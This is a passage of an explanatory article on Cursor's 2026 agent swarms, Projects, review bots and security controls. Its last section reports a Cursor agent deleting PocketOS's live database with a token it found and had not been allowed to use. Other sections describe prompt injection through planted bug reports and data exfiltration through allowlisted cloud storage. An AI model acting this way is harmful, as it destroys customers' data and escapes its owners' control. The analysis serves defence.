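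Finally, Lin stopped requiring every commit to compile. Compiling translates source code into a program the computer can run, and a single typo can make it fail. Under the old rule, a small error in shared code could halt the whole swarm, because agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Without the rule, agents continued their own tasks and relied on another agent to fix the error soon. Lin reported that the number of errors stayed low and steady, and suggested a clean-up pass before any release.

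#### A week without steering

At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once, around 300 to a machine, and each machine worked on a different part of the browser. Lin showed Willison the status screen of a machine working on CSS, the language that controls a page's appearance. After nearly 46 hours, it listed nine planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished. Lin could stop a run but couldn't send it a correction. The longest run lasted about a week.

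Without a person to correct them, the agents needed other ways to find their mistakes. The repository included the official web standards, the Rust compiler caught many errors, and the harness gave the model screenshots to compare with a picture of the correct page.

The wording of the first instructions mattered more than in an ordinary session because nobody could change it later. When Lin told the agents to implement the standards, they spent their effort on features that few websites use. Planners told to "Generate many tasks" produced only a few, but they planned much more ambitiously when told to "Generate 20-100 tasks". Lin also found that prohibitions such as "no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish.

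### The browser's critics

Cursor published the code of the browser, FastRender, on 14 January 2026. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, gave its size as over a million lines in 1,000 files, while Truell wrote on X that it had more than three million. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, attributes most of the difference to what is counted. The repository's Rust files contain 3.16 million lines if the count includes other people's libraries, test files and the agents' working notes.

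Two days later, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly either. Cursor had not provided build instructions or named a version that worked.

Lin's tolerance for errors could explain this. If a few of several hundred agents always have an unfixed mistake in shared code, no snapshot will compile, however quickly each mistake is fixed. The clean-up pass is then essential, and Cursor had published the code without an adequate one. Lin replied on the forum Hacker News, as wilsonzlin, that the repository was a "live incubator" for the harness, and merged a newer version that fixed the build.

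In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note with the same title as Lin's post, Willison (2026) describes building that version on a Mac and using it to open Google's home page and his own blog. Both pages were legible, with faults such as a huge plus sign floating near the search button. One of the agents had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive, because the engine for it was unfinished. Nelle told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

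#### Was it "from scratch"?

Truell had described the rendering engine as "from-scratch". On Hacker News, nindalf pointed out that the project used two libraries associated with Servo, an open-source browser engine that Mozilla started, and one for QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. The browser therefore seemed to nindalf to be "just calling out to code written by humans".

The agents had chosen nearly all of these libraries themselves. One added QuickJS rather than wait for other agents to finish the browser's own JavaScript engine. Lin, again as wilsonzlin, agreed that the agents should have written some of these parts, but said they had built much else, including the code for drawing pages. Lin later blamed the instructions for not specifying what to avoid. A subsequent run had a list of forbidden libraries.

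Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, agreed in the same discussion that the agents had done more than connect libraries, but he thought their code was worse than a copy. He wrote that the code that decides when to redraw a page didn't follow web standards, and he called the result "a uniquely bad design" that could never become a real browser engine. He thought AI could help build one if experts set the patterns and agents filled in features.

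An outside measurement supports the complaint about quality. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 stars for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the company has measured. Changes would take about four times as long as in a four-star codebase. The company sells the tool that produced these scores and advises businesses on code quality, so it has a reason to warn about messy code, but it scores all code on the same scale.

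Software Improvement Group also cites an estimate that the project used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices.

At the end of January, embedding-shapes built a rival browser with a single Codex agent in three days. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, Willison (2026) found that the 20,000-line browser displayed the blog well, apart from a missing image. He had expected such a project to need a large swarm and millions of lines. The comparison with FastRender isn't quite fair, since a skilled programmer steered the single agent throughout and the operating system handled text and images. Lin was also studying the harness and never meant FastRender for use. Still, Cursor had not shown that 2,000 agents built a better browser than one agent would have.

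### Other tasks for the swarm

Cursor also tried the system on its own code. Agents spent more than three weeks moving it from the Solid framework to React, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. In January, Lin said the new code passed the automated tests but still needed careful review. Another long-running agent made video rendering in an upcoming product 25 times faster, and Cursor merged that change.

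In spring 2026, Cursor worked with the chip maker NVIDIA on GPU kernels, the small programs that run an AI model's calculations on a graphics chip. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues, describes three weeks of work on 235 kernels. This work suits a swarm because an agent can measure its progress by timing the kernel. The test also rejected any result faster than the chip could physically produce, since that would be a sign of cheating.

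The swarm beat the baseline on 149 kernels (63%), and the average speedup was 38%. A single agent had already optimized the baseline, so the result offers some comparison between the swarm and one agent. But the swarm had three weeks and 27 GPUs, and part of its gain may come from trying more versions. Its median score was 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is the baseline and 1 is the limit of the hardware. Its matrix multiplication kernel reached 86% of the speed of NVIDIA's own version, which the company's engineers have spent years on.

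### The July redesign

In July 2026, Lin (2026) presented a new version of the swarm in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. It kept the tree structure, in which planners split the goal into pieces and workers carry out the smallest ones, the leaves. Cursor usually gives planning to the strongest models and the leaves to faster, cheaper ones.

The tree saves room in each agent's context window, as subagents do on a smaller scale. A worker needs room only for its own task, and a planner reads short reports instead of code. Lin suspects that swarms scale because of this more than because the agents work in parallel. (The coordinator in Cursor's later Projects feature also delegates and writes no code.)

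However, a worker that sees only its own task can't tell when agents in another branch of the tree have made a different assumption.

#### A replacement for Git

The browser swarm used Git and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Git locks some of its shared files while it updates them. This hardly matters for one developer, but it leaves hundreds of agents waiting. Cursor therefore wrote its own version control system, and the new swarm has peaked at about 1,000 commits a second. Every change passes through this system, so conflicts between agents' work appear there first, and Cursor built several of the remedies below into it.

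#### What goes wrong, and the remedies

Lin calls the first problem "split-brain design". Two planners working independently build the same concept in different ways. In the web shop, one planner's workers might round a discount on each item while the other planner's workers round it on the whole order. Separate worktrees wouldn't prevent this, and Git might report no conflict, but some customers would pay a cent more than the checkout showed.

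The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes the remedy. Agents write their design decisions in shared documents, and code that relies on a decision includes a reference to it, which the compiler checks. If somebody removes the decision about rounding, the code that relied on it should fail to compile, which reveals the problem before the code reaches customers. Cursor also uses these documents when planners know about each other but keep making competing edits.

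The new swarm gives each merge conflict to an agent that wrote neither change. In the browser experiment, workers resolved their own conflicts, so each could favour its own version.

Conflicts are common in large files because many tasks require editing them. Workers can now flag a file that has grown too big, and an agent from outside the task splits it into smaller ones.

Another problem is that the models have learned from working with people to leave the core of a codebase alone. In a new project that nobody else is using, a poor early decision therefore stays in place and later agents build around it. Cursor now lets agents deliberately make breaking changes to shared code outside their own tasks. The compiler then lists every place that no longer fits the change.

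Cursor gives each reviewer different material. One sees everything the worker did, another only the finished output, and a third only the codebase. Reviewers who read the same text would tend to miss the same bugs, just as models in `/best-of-n` tend to fail on the same tasks.

Finally, the agents maintain a "field guide", a folder of notes on surprising things they have discovered. Every new agent receives these notes at the start. Without them, each new agent could waste time on the same problem. The folder has a line limit, which forces the agents to drop less useful notes and keeps the notes from filling their context windows.

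### Rebuilding SQLite

To test whether all this helped, Cursor returned to a task that the old swarm had failed. SQLite is a small database program that many phone and desktop apps contain. Cursor gave each swarm SQLite's 835-page manual and told it to write the same database in Rust. The agents had no access to SQLite's source code, its tests, the program itself or the internet.

Cursor graded the results with sqllogictest, a collection of millions of queries with known answers, and didn't tell the agents that the test existed. The expected answers come from running the same queries on other databases, such as MySQL, according to SQLite's *About Sqllogictest*. After each run, Cursor's staff also read the code to look for cheating.

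Hidden tests matter because agents can easily miss the same thing in their code and in their own tests. *Building SQLite with a small swarm* describes a similar database that Claude, Codex and Gemini wrote in February, which passed all 282 of the agents' own tests. A reader soon reported that joining an unknown value to "hello" returned "NULLhello". In SQL, the language of database queries, the result should be unknown too.

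The old and new swarms had the same models and amount of time. In two of the four mixes, one model did all the work, while in the other two a strong model planned and Composer 2.5, Cursor's cheap model, did the rest. The costs in this table come from The Decoder, which read them from Cursor's chart.

| Planner and worker | Cost | New swarm after four hours | New swarm in the end | Old swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
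| Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | 73–85% | 100% | 97% in the end |
| Grok 4.5 for both | $1,928 | 80% | 100% | Paused before two hours |
| Fable 5 and Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | 73–85% | 100% | 100% in the end |
| GPT-5.5 for both | $10,565 | 73–85% | 100% | 11–77% after four hours |

The four-hour figures are ranges across the mixes, except for Grok's 80%. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 without a cheaper model, which cost $5,153 and $20,057 respectively, but graded those runs only informally.

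After four hours, the new swarm was ahead of the old one in every mix, but in at least one mix the gap was at most eight points, since the best old run had reached 77% and no new run was above 85%. A gap that small could easily close an hour later, because the agents chose their own order of work. Some built foundations for hours with a low score and then improved suddenly, while others scored early and levelled off.

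#### Fewer commits and less code

The two swarms differed much more in how they worked. With Grok 4.5, the old swarm made 68,000 commits in about two hours and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts. The rate of conflicts was still rising when Cursor paused the run. One file, edited by 1,173 agents, accounted for 7,771 of the conflicts.

The new swarm made commits at about a seventieth of that rate, or roughly eight a minute. This was far below the 1,000 a second that its version control system could handle, so speed can't explain its better result. Over four hours it had fewer than 1,000 conflicts, with at most 47 in any one file. If it kept up the same pace, it made about 2,000 commits, so nearly half of them could still have caused a conflict. Much of the drop in total conflicts comes from making fewer commits.

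The code's structure also suggests less duplication. The old Grok run divided its database into 54 packages, including three for SQL, while the new one settled on nine early and never added another. In the Fable mix, both swarms eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines for the engine and the new one used 9,908. In the Opus mix, the new swarm used only 4,645 lines, while the old one used 19,013 and still failed 3% of the tests. The smaller codebases are probably the most encouraging result for Cursor, given the complaints about FastRender's bulk.

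#### Where the money went

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run, and usually more than 90%. In the run that combined Opus and Composer, the Composer workers cost $411, leaving about $928 for the Opus planner, which used far fewer tokens at a much higher price per token. When GPT-5.5 did everything, the workers alone cost $9,373, about 23 times as much as the Composer workers.

The Decoder attributes that gap almost entirely to price, but its own token counts show that usage also contributed. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens in total, and the Opus mix used 2.6 billion. The GPT-5.5 workers were more expensive per token and also used several times as many tokens, so a developer can't assume that replacing them with Composer would always save as much.

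The planner also affects how much the workers cost. Fable costs about twice as much per token as Opus, but it planned so briefly that its planning cost slightly less. Its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus's workers did, and must have cost more than $1,300. Perhaps Fable's shorter instructions left more for Composer to work out.

Lin concludes that a large project needs a frontier model at only a few moments, such as the first division of the work and the main design decisions. The results are consistent with this, but Cursor didn't run Composer as both planner and worker, so it is hard to know how much the expensive planner contributed.

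### What a perfect score leaves out

The test checks only whether the database gives the right answer. The SQLite project says the test doesn't cover speed, memory and disk use, transactions, or what happens when several programs use the database at once. A shop using a database with a perfect score could still sell its last coat to two customers, or lose an order if the power failed while the database was saving it. In 2023, the real SQLite library had about 155,800 lines of code and 590 times as much test code, according to the project. The swarm's version had 4,645 lines. Differences in language and features account for some of the gap, but part of it is probably work that sqllogictest doesn't check.

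SQLite is also an unusually convenient target. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, a set of notes on the experiment, points out that most real projects have nothing like its test suite. Few have an 835-page manual either. The models were probably also trained on SQLite's source code, which has been public for decades, and cutting off internet access doesn't remove what they learned. A company that wants a swarm to replace its billing system would first have to write down what the system should do. Lin expects writing such specifications to be the scarce part of software engineering from now on.

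Cursor chose the task, built both swarms and graded them, and the cheap worker that did so well is its own product. SpaceX, which makes Grok with Cursor's help, had already agreed to buy the company. Lin effectively reports one graded run per mix for each swarm, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary if Cursor repeated the runs. Cursor published code only from the informally graded Opus run, so outsiders can't inspect the databases behind the four official scores.

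Cursor had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol, but with that model the swarm went into runaway spirals unlike anything the other models had produced. Lin attributes this to the model's sensitivity to the exact wording of prompts. Cursor had no time to adjust the prompts, so it used GPT-5.5 instead. Lin's explanation is reasonable, but the results, in which the new swarm won with every mix of models, exclude the mix in which it failed.

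Cursor showed that its new swarm was better than its old one, and that a cheap model could write most of the code. None of the graded runs used a single agent, so a developer can't use the results to choose between a swarm and one good agent.

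## Projects and the coordinator agent, September to November 2026

In the order-export example, the developer wrote a prompt for each of three agents, answered a question, sent corrections and decided what to merge first. In Projects, which Cursor launched in beta on 10 September 2026, a coordinator agent does much of this work. The developer describes a large job to it, such as a new feature or a whole app. According to Cursor, the coordinator plans the work, starts other agents to do it and brings the results back for the developer to check.

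An ordinary agent can start subagents too, but it also writes code. The coordinator doesn't, so it is always free to take new instructions, as Lindh explains in *Introducing Projects*, a post written with Alexi Robbins. Cursor's swarms had a similar rule for planners, after an earlier lead agent took over its workers' tasks. A Project can also run for months and use thousands of subagents.

With a coordinator, the shop's developer could have asked for the whole export in one message. The coordinator would have given two of the agents the same route address and told one of them when to remove its stand-in. But it might also have decided by itself whether to include refunded orders, and the developer might not have learned that there was a decision to make.

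### A computer, shared files and subscriptions

Like a cloud agent, a Project runs on its own computer in a data centre, so it keeps running when the developer closes their laptop. If something needs testing on the developer's machine, the coordinator starts a local agent there, so the developer no longer has to move an agent from the cloud by hand.

No context window can hold months of conversation, so a Project also keeps a set of shared files. Agents use them to record research, artifacts, facts about the codebase and the developer's preferences. If one agent works out how to test the shop's payment service and records the instructions, later agents can follow them. Cursor copies the files to every cloud and local machine that the Project's agents use.

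This copying can fail. *Projects Context Bug* (Tilipman, 2026), a forum post from 30 September, describes a failure after Tilipman's team ran some of Cursor's agent software on its own Mac. The software updated itself and began saving the index of the shared files in a new format that the newest desktop app couldn't read, so the Project's Context panel stopped working. The team reset the index three times in about 21 hours, but each time the panel broke again within minutes of restarting the updated software. The team then blocked the updates and started an older version by hand.

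Subscriptions let the coordinator act without a new prompt. It can watch a Slack channel, run on a schedule or follow all of a developer's PRs, fixing failed CI runs and responding when a PR opens or merges. If the developer points it at the shop's bug-report channel, it assigns an agent to each new bug. Cursor's earlier automations could also start agents this way, but a coordinator already has the notes from the rest of the Project, which may include the team's reason for charging for delivery on a discounted order.

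One commit may trigger many separate CI checks. In September, Tech Dev Notes recorded a type of subscription that waits for all of them and then sends the agent one result, naming any that failed. One check that hangs can therefore delay the result.

### Reading fewer of the changes

Cursor recommends Projects for migrations, in which a team replaces a framework or a style of code everywhere it appears. Its engineers have used them to adopt new frameworks and replace styling systems across hundreds of PRs. The developer and the coordinator first agree on a safe approach, then the coordinator applies it to the codebase one part at a time. Lindh writes that the developer reads each PR closely early on. As the changes hold up, the developer reviews less and the coordinator continues on its own.

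Suppose the team wants to convert the web shop's stored prices from dollars to whole cents to avoid rounding errors, and the migration takes 300 PRs. The developer reads the first 50 closely and finds no mistakes. But if 6% of the PRs contained a mistake, there would still be about a 5% chance that the first 50 would all be correct (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). The developer therefore can't confidently rule out an error rate a little below 6%, which would mean roughly 14 bad PRs among the remaining 250.

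Even this depends on the later PRs resembling the first 50. Lindh describes suitable migrations as "easy to start and difficult to finish", so the hardest changes may well come last, when the developer is reading least. The developer could more safely decide how closely to read each PR based on what it changes, skimming changes to product pages but reading every change to payments, however well the earlier ones had gone.

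Lindh's other example is a Project that keeps Cursor's design system, its set of standard interface components, consistent. At first, an engineer reviewed every fix and corrected the bad ones. The coordinator now scans every new PR and moves suitable components into the design system. When it finds the same mistake twice, it adds a lint rule, an automatic check for a code pattern. Lindh expected the Project to touch 20 to 100 PRs a day. Reviewing 100 PRs at five minutes each would take more than eight hours, so the engineer checks in only "where attention is needed". Lindh doesn't explain how the engineer finds out where that is, and if the coordinator decides, it could overlook its own mistakes.

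#### One wrong note, many wrong changes

Suppose early in the shop's migration, an agent writes in the shared files, "The refund service expects dollars, so divide by 100 before calling it." The note is correct at the time. Two weeks later another agent converts the refund service to cents, and nobody updates the note. Agents that read it keep dividing by 100, and a customer who should get $12 back gets 12 cents. The agents' tests may pass, because the agents based them on the same note.

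Migrations are especially prone to this problem because they change the code that the notes describe. A wrong note can go unnoticed until a customer complains, whereas a wrong lint rule would block somebody's correct code and that person would probably report it.

Anthropic launched a similar feature, Claude Code Projects, a week after Cursor's. *Orchestration Is the Easy Part of an Agent Fleet* (Churchill, 2026) compares it with a similar system that Churchill's team had built and run for months. Getting agents to work in parallel took the team "a weekend of plumbing". Keeping the shared memory accurate was the hard part, because ten agents that rely on one outdated fact all make the same mistake. The account is based on one team's experience, not a measurement, but Cursor's design has the same weakness.

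A repeated mistake is easier to find than ten different ones. If ten of the remaining 250 PRs contain the refund error and the developer reads 25 PRs at random, the chance of reading at least one of the ten is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). After finding one, the developer can correct the note and search for the others, so reading a few PRs at random is worth the time even late in a migration. It is also worth writing a test that sends a $12 refund through the real service and checks the amount that arrives, as long as whoever writes it doesn't rely on the note.

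On 10 November, Cursor opened Projects to whole teams. Khandelwal's *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer* describes a shared workspace where an engineer, a designer and a product manager can each direct a coordinator. The team shares one set of context, and one person's agents can communicate with another's. The designer's agents no longer need the engineer to explain how the checkout works, but they can also pick up the engineer's outdated notes.

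### Six times as many pull requests

Lindh reports that new users of Projects merge 30% more PRs and that people who mainly use Projects merge six times as many. These are Cursor's own figures, and Lindh doesn't give the number of users, the period or the comparison group. The figures follow a description of how Cursor's staff use Projects, so they may cover only those staff.

People also choose whether to use Projects, and that choice probably depends on their work. At a company with ten engineers, two might work on migrations and merge 60 small PRs a month each, while the other eight build features and merge ten each. If only those two choose Projects, because it suits migrations, they will each merge six times as many PRs as each of their colleagues, even if Projects had no effect on anyone's output. Comparing each engineer with their own past output doesn't fully solve the problem, because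 people may start using Projects when they get a big job.

PRs also vary in size, which is a problem for Cursor's count of cloud agents' PRs too. If a coordinator splits a 600-line change among six agents, it counts as six PRs instead of one, even though the amount of software is the same.

Some of the increase may also come from lighter review. A developer who spends three hours a day reading nine PRs has 20 minutes for each. With six times as many PRs, they have three minutes and 20 seconds for each. Fixing any mistakes they miss would take time later, which a count of merged PRs doesn't include. To measure what Projects contributes, Cursor could randomly assign similar jobs to people with and without it, then compare the total hours, including review and repairs.

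### Watching a change after its release

Lalkaka wrote in *Bots for the last mile* on 23 September that "writing code is no longer the slow part." The post announced a bot for security review and another, Rollouts, that follows a change from its PR until it is working for customers. Both are for Teams and Enterprise plans.

Before anyone merges a PR, Rollouts reads the diff and writes a monitoring plan, which the developer can edit. The plan lists the risks, the effects the change should have, and any effects that the team's existing measurements wouldn't show. For the shop's refund change, it might propose watching the average refund, or point out that the shop doesn't record refund amounts.

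After the release, Rollouts compares the measurements with those from before. If the average refund fell from $30 to 30 cents, it would flag the suspected change. Depending on the team's settings, it would then message the author, pause a gradual release, or open a PR to reverse the change and wait for approval. Lalkaka says Rollouts can spot a problem limited to one part of a service in one region and distinguish intended effects from faults. The post gives no rate of missed problems or false alarms. Some customers would receive the wrong refund before Rollouts could react, so it can limit the damage from light review but can't replace review.

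### Agents defined in code

Cursor built Rollouts with a framework that it released to customers on 20 October as the Agent SDK. Developers direct most agents by typing to them, but with the SDK a team writes an agent as a small software project, with instructions in text files, tools in TypeScript, and evals (tests of the agent's behavior). The team can deploy the agent to Cursor's servers with one command or run it on its own servers.

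An SDK agent can respond to events such as a new PR, assess the risk, send the PR to the right reviewers and approve it if it meets the team's policy. Because the policy is in version control, colleagues can review changes to it like any other code, and they have a better record of it than a series of chat messages to a coordinator. They can also test a new version by replaying past events. If somebody loosened the rule for automatic approval, a replay could show which of last month's PRs would have skipped human review.

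Lalkaka's *Introducing the Agent SDK* describes kb-reviewer, an agent that a team at Cursor built in about a day to check every PR against its large, fast-growing collection of lessons from past work. The agent flags any change that contradicts a recorded lesson and cites the note, so an engineer can correct either the code or the note. In the shop, it would flag the work of an agent that rightly ignored the outdated refund note, which would lead somebody to the note. It would not flag the agents that followed the note, because their code agrees with it.

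### Canvases, voice calls and side chats

Cursor also added ways to follow agents without reading each conversation. Since 16 October, cloud agents have been able to build canvases, interactive pages that a developer can share with the team by link. A canvas might hold a chart or a live view of a team's tasks. For the shop's migration, a canvas could list the files that still use dollars, though the list's accuracy would depend on the agent's search.

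In the voice calls that Cursor introduced in November, a separate voice agent listens, answers and passes coding work to the agent in the chat. According to Cursor's *Voice Chat with Agents* (2026), the developer can ask what changed in a diff, search earlier messages or switch between a Project's workers. The developer usually hears a short update instead of the full written reply, which is handy for checking progress on a walk. But a one-sentence update could easily leave out a worker's doubt about the refund service.

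Two smaller changes help developers manage interruptions. Tech Dev Notes reported in August that developers could send a correction to a busy agent, which would receive it at its next tool call instead of at the end of its turn. In September, the `/side` command let developers ask a question in a separate conversation without disturbing the main conversation.

### Grok Build instead of Cursor 4

Tilipman's Cursor 3 desktop app was on version 3.22 at the end of September, and the 3.x releases continued into the autumn. On 30 November, SpaceXSI announced that it had rewritten the app from scratch, and renamed it Grok Build rather than Cursor 4. Grok Build was already the name of SpaceX's terminal coding tool, which now runs on Cursor's harness.

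Between April and the rewrite, the Agents Window gained projects in the left menu, each with a panel for its shared context. It also gained a button for starting a voice call, which replaced Send when an agent was idle and the prompt box was empty. The rewritten window is in open beta, with a wider release planned over the coming weeks, so many developers may still have the older one. SpaceXSI says the new app is three to ten times faster and uses less memory, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build as SpaceX Retires the $60B Code Editor's Name*. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) gives a reported threefold improvement in responsiveness for the agent management interface.

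The company also says a small team used Grok Build's own agents to finish the rewrite in a few weeks, after expecting it to take several months. Software estimates are often wrong, so the original estimate is a weak baseline, but the agents evidently did a large job quickly. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, sees verification becoming the biggest bottleneck as agents take on this kind of work.

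The editor, existing agent sessions and other companies' models still work. AlternativeTo reports that OpenAI's models also remain available for now, because the companies extended the 12 November cutoff without announcing a new date. Developers who start agents by tagging @Cursor have until 7 December to switch to @Build, and any shared Project notes with instructions to use the old tag will also need correcting.

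## Permissions, secrets and security incidents in 2026

A Project's coordinator can start agents at night, and an automation can start one whenever somebody posts in Slack. Because nobody is there to stop a bad command, the developer or an administrator has to decide in advance what an agent may do. A local agent runs on the same machine as the developer's files and passwords, so Cursor normally checks its actions one by one. A cloud agent runs on its own machine and never asks for approval.

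### Who approves a command

Local agents have three run modes, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. In Allowlist mode, the agent can run the commands on a list without asking. Run Everything removes the checks altogether. Auto-review, the recommended default since version 3.6 came out on 29 May, applies up to three checks to each terminal command, web request or call to an outside tool:

1. If the action is on the developer's allowlist, it runs immediately.
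2. If it is a terminal command that can work inside a sandbox, which restricts its access to files and the network, it runs there.
3. Anything else goes to a classifier, a small language model on Cursor's servers, which allows or blocks it.

After a block, the agent can try another approach or ask the developer.

Asking the developer to approve every action works badly with several agents. If five agents working on the web shop each stop for approval every three minutes, the developer gets 100 prompts an hour. At 30 seconds each, including the time it takes to remember what that agent is doing, the prompts take up 50 minutes, and the agents spend much of the hour waiting. Clicking Allow after three seconds cuts this to five minutes, but the developer could then miss a dangerous command. One prompt might be for `python reset_db.py`, and it would look the same in all five worktrees. In four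 of them, the command would empty a test database. In the fifth, it would empty the live database, because somebody has pasted that database's address into the settings file.

Gomes and McPeak also say in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading prompts carefully after seeing many similar ones. Auto-review shows developers fewer prompts, and its classifier can open `reset_db.py` to see what it does, which a developer in a hurry probably wouldn't do.

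It can still wrongly allow or block an action. Developers can give it instructions in plain English, such as "Every command that resets a database should go through approval first", but these only make a block more likely. Cursor's security documentation, in a copy Tech Dev Notes (2026) saved in June, calls the run modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

### What the local sandbox restricts

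The operating system enforces the sandbox, so it works even when a model doesn't follow its instructions. A sandboxed command can read and change most files in the project. Outside the project, it can write only to temporary folders and paths the developer has approved. Cursor also protects a few files inside the project, including Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically on events such as commits. An agent that could edit a hook could run its own code outside the sandbox the next time the developer made a commit.

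Reading is much less restricted. By default, a local agent can read files outside the project without asking, so an agent fixing the shop might open notes from another job that contain a password. Version 3.23, released on 1 October, added an optional setting that makes the agent ask first.

Sandboxed commands can normally reach only the domains the developer or team has listed and nearly 100 that Cursor allows by default, mostly sites for downloading software. `reset_db.py` therefore couldn't reach a live database at an address outside those domains. If the command failed for this reason, the agent could try running it again outside the sandbox, and the classifier would review that attempt.

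The sandbox does little to protect the project itself. In a forum thread from the spring, *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled*, a user complained that agents could mess up a local Git branch even without network access, and asked Cursor to apply the allowlist inside the sandbox too. Cursor has a separate protection that makes agents ask before deleting files, but an agent can also ruin a file by overwriting it.

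### Cloud agents' secrets and network access

Cloud agents run all their terminal commands without approval. According to Cursor's *Security overview*, the agents' virtual machines are in a separate Amazon cloud account from the rest of Cursor's systems, and an agent can open only repositories that the person who started it can open. This protects the developer's laptop and other customers, but not the services that an agent can log in to from its machine.

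An agent that tests the shop's checkout may need a key for the payment service. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* describes three ways to supply such values:

| Type | Can the model see the value? | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Environment Variable | Yes | Settings that aren't sensitive, such as a public web address |
| Runtime Secret | No, Cursor replaces it with a placeholder in command results, transcripts and commits | Passwords and keys that the running code needs |
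| Build Secret | No, it isn't on the running machine | Credentials for installing private packages |

A Runtime Secret is hidden from the model, but the shop's code must be able to read it, and other programs on the machine can read it too. An agent could therefore run a command that sends the payment key to another server without ever seeing the key. For cloud services, Cursor recommends tokens that expire quickly, which limits how long a thief could use one. Since version 3.0, according to Cursor, teams can restrict creating, editing and deleting shared secrets to administrators.

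Cursor's cloud agents have open internet access by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex cuts off internet access after setup unless the customer turns it on. Cursor's customers can limit their agents to Cursor's default list of domains plus their own, or to their own list alone, but Cursor's services and the sites that host the code are always reachable. A developer's own setting normally overrides the team's, and only Enterprise administrators can prevent this by locking the team's setting.

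The default list is the same one the local sandbox uses. It includes every address ending in `googleapis.com`, which covers Google's cloud storage, where anyone can rent space. An agent could therefore upload stolen data to space that an attacker had rented there. Cursor warns customers about this same risk when it tells them not to allow every Amazon storage address in a region. A team with sensitive code is safer using only its own list.

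### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An attacker can influence an agent without having access to it, by planting instructions in text the agent will read. The harness puts the developer's request, the project's files and any web pages the agent opens into one prompt, and the model can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. For example, a stranger could report a real delivery bug in the shop and add a paragraph telling AI agents to upload the settings file "for diagnosis". A colleague would find this odd, and a model may well ignore it, but sometimes the model will upload the file.

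This is called prompt injection. Fortune (2025) reported critical flaws that left coding tools from Cursor, GitHub and Google vulnerable to it. Automations are particularly exposed because they may read messages from strangers while nobody is watching.

No single safeguard covers every outcome. Network rules can stop the upload, Runtime Secrets keep passwords out of the text that the agent might copy, and developers can hide sensitive files from the agent. But the agent could still follow a hidden instruction to weaken the shop's login code, so Cursor relies on people to review the agent's draft pull request.

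Some agent-written code is merged without a recorded human review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 agent-written pull requests that public projects merged in May and early June 2026. On GitHub, 87.5% of Cursor's pull requests had a human reviewer, compared with 55.7% for all agents. The sample is small, especially for any one product, and a developer can read a change without leaving a formal review.

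Security Reviewer, the bot that Cursor released alongside Rollouts, reads every pull request in the context of the whole codebase. It looks for problems such as passwords in the code, dependencies with known vulnerabilities, and missing permission checks. If an agent reorganized the shop's code and the order export no longer checked that the user was an administrator, an ordinary scanner might find no suspicious line to flag. The bot is meant to detect the missing check, explain how somebody could exploit it, and propose a fix.

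Lalkaka reports that average review time fell from 4.8 to 3.8 minutes, and that developers accepted 60–70% of the bot's comments, up from 45–50%. The comments therefore seem to have become more useful, but neither figure measures how many vulnerabilities the bot misses. The bot is also a language model reading text that an attacker may have influenced, so it could presumably follow hidden instructions itself.

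### The deletion of PocketOS's database

An agent can do serious damage without any attacker. One deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, gives a detailed account.

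A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept on the same volume.

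The next morning, Saturday, the rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

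#### What the model did

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything or to use that token. When Crane asked why it had done so, it replied with a list of the rules it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. A model writes such an explanation after the event, so it may not match what led to the action. According to the reply, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, which is at least consistent with what happened.

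The rule it quoted also forbids destructive Git commands, but a request to a hosting company isn't a Git command. Crane says the project also had its own safety rules. In any case, Crane is right that written rules are only advice to a model.

#### What the permissions allowed

Crane doesn't say which run mode the agent was in. Auto-review came out five weeks later. Under its default settings today, the sandbox would have blocked the request, because Railway's address isn't on Cursor's list. The classifier would then have had to judge any attempt to send the request from outside the sandbox, and might have got this wrong. Cursor's protection against deleting files wouldn't have helped, since the agent deleted nothing on the developer's machine.

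Moving the agent to the cloud wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because with the same token and open internet access, it could have sent the same request.

#### What the hosting set-up made possible

PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's tokens allowed any action in the account. Crane says Railway gave no warning of this and asked for no confirmation before deleting the volume. PocketOS had left the token in a file that the agent could read and had no recent backup elsewhere.

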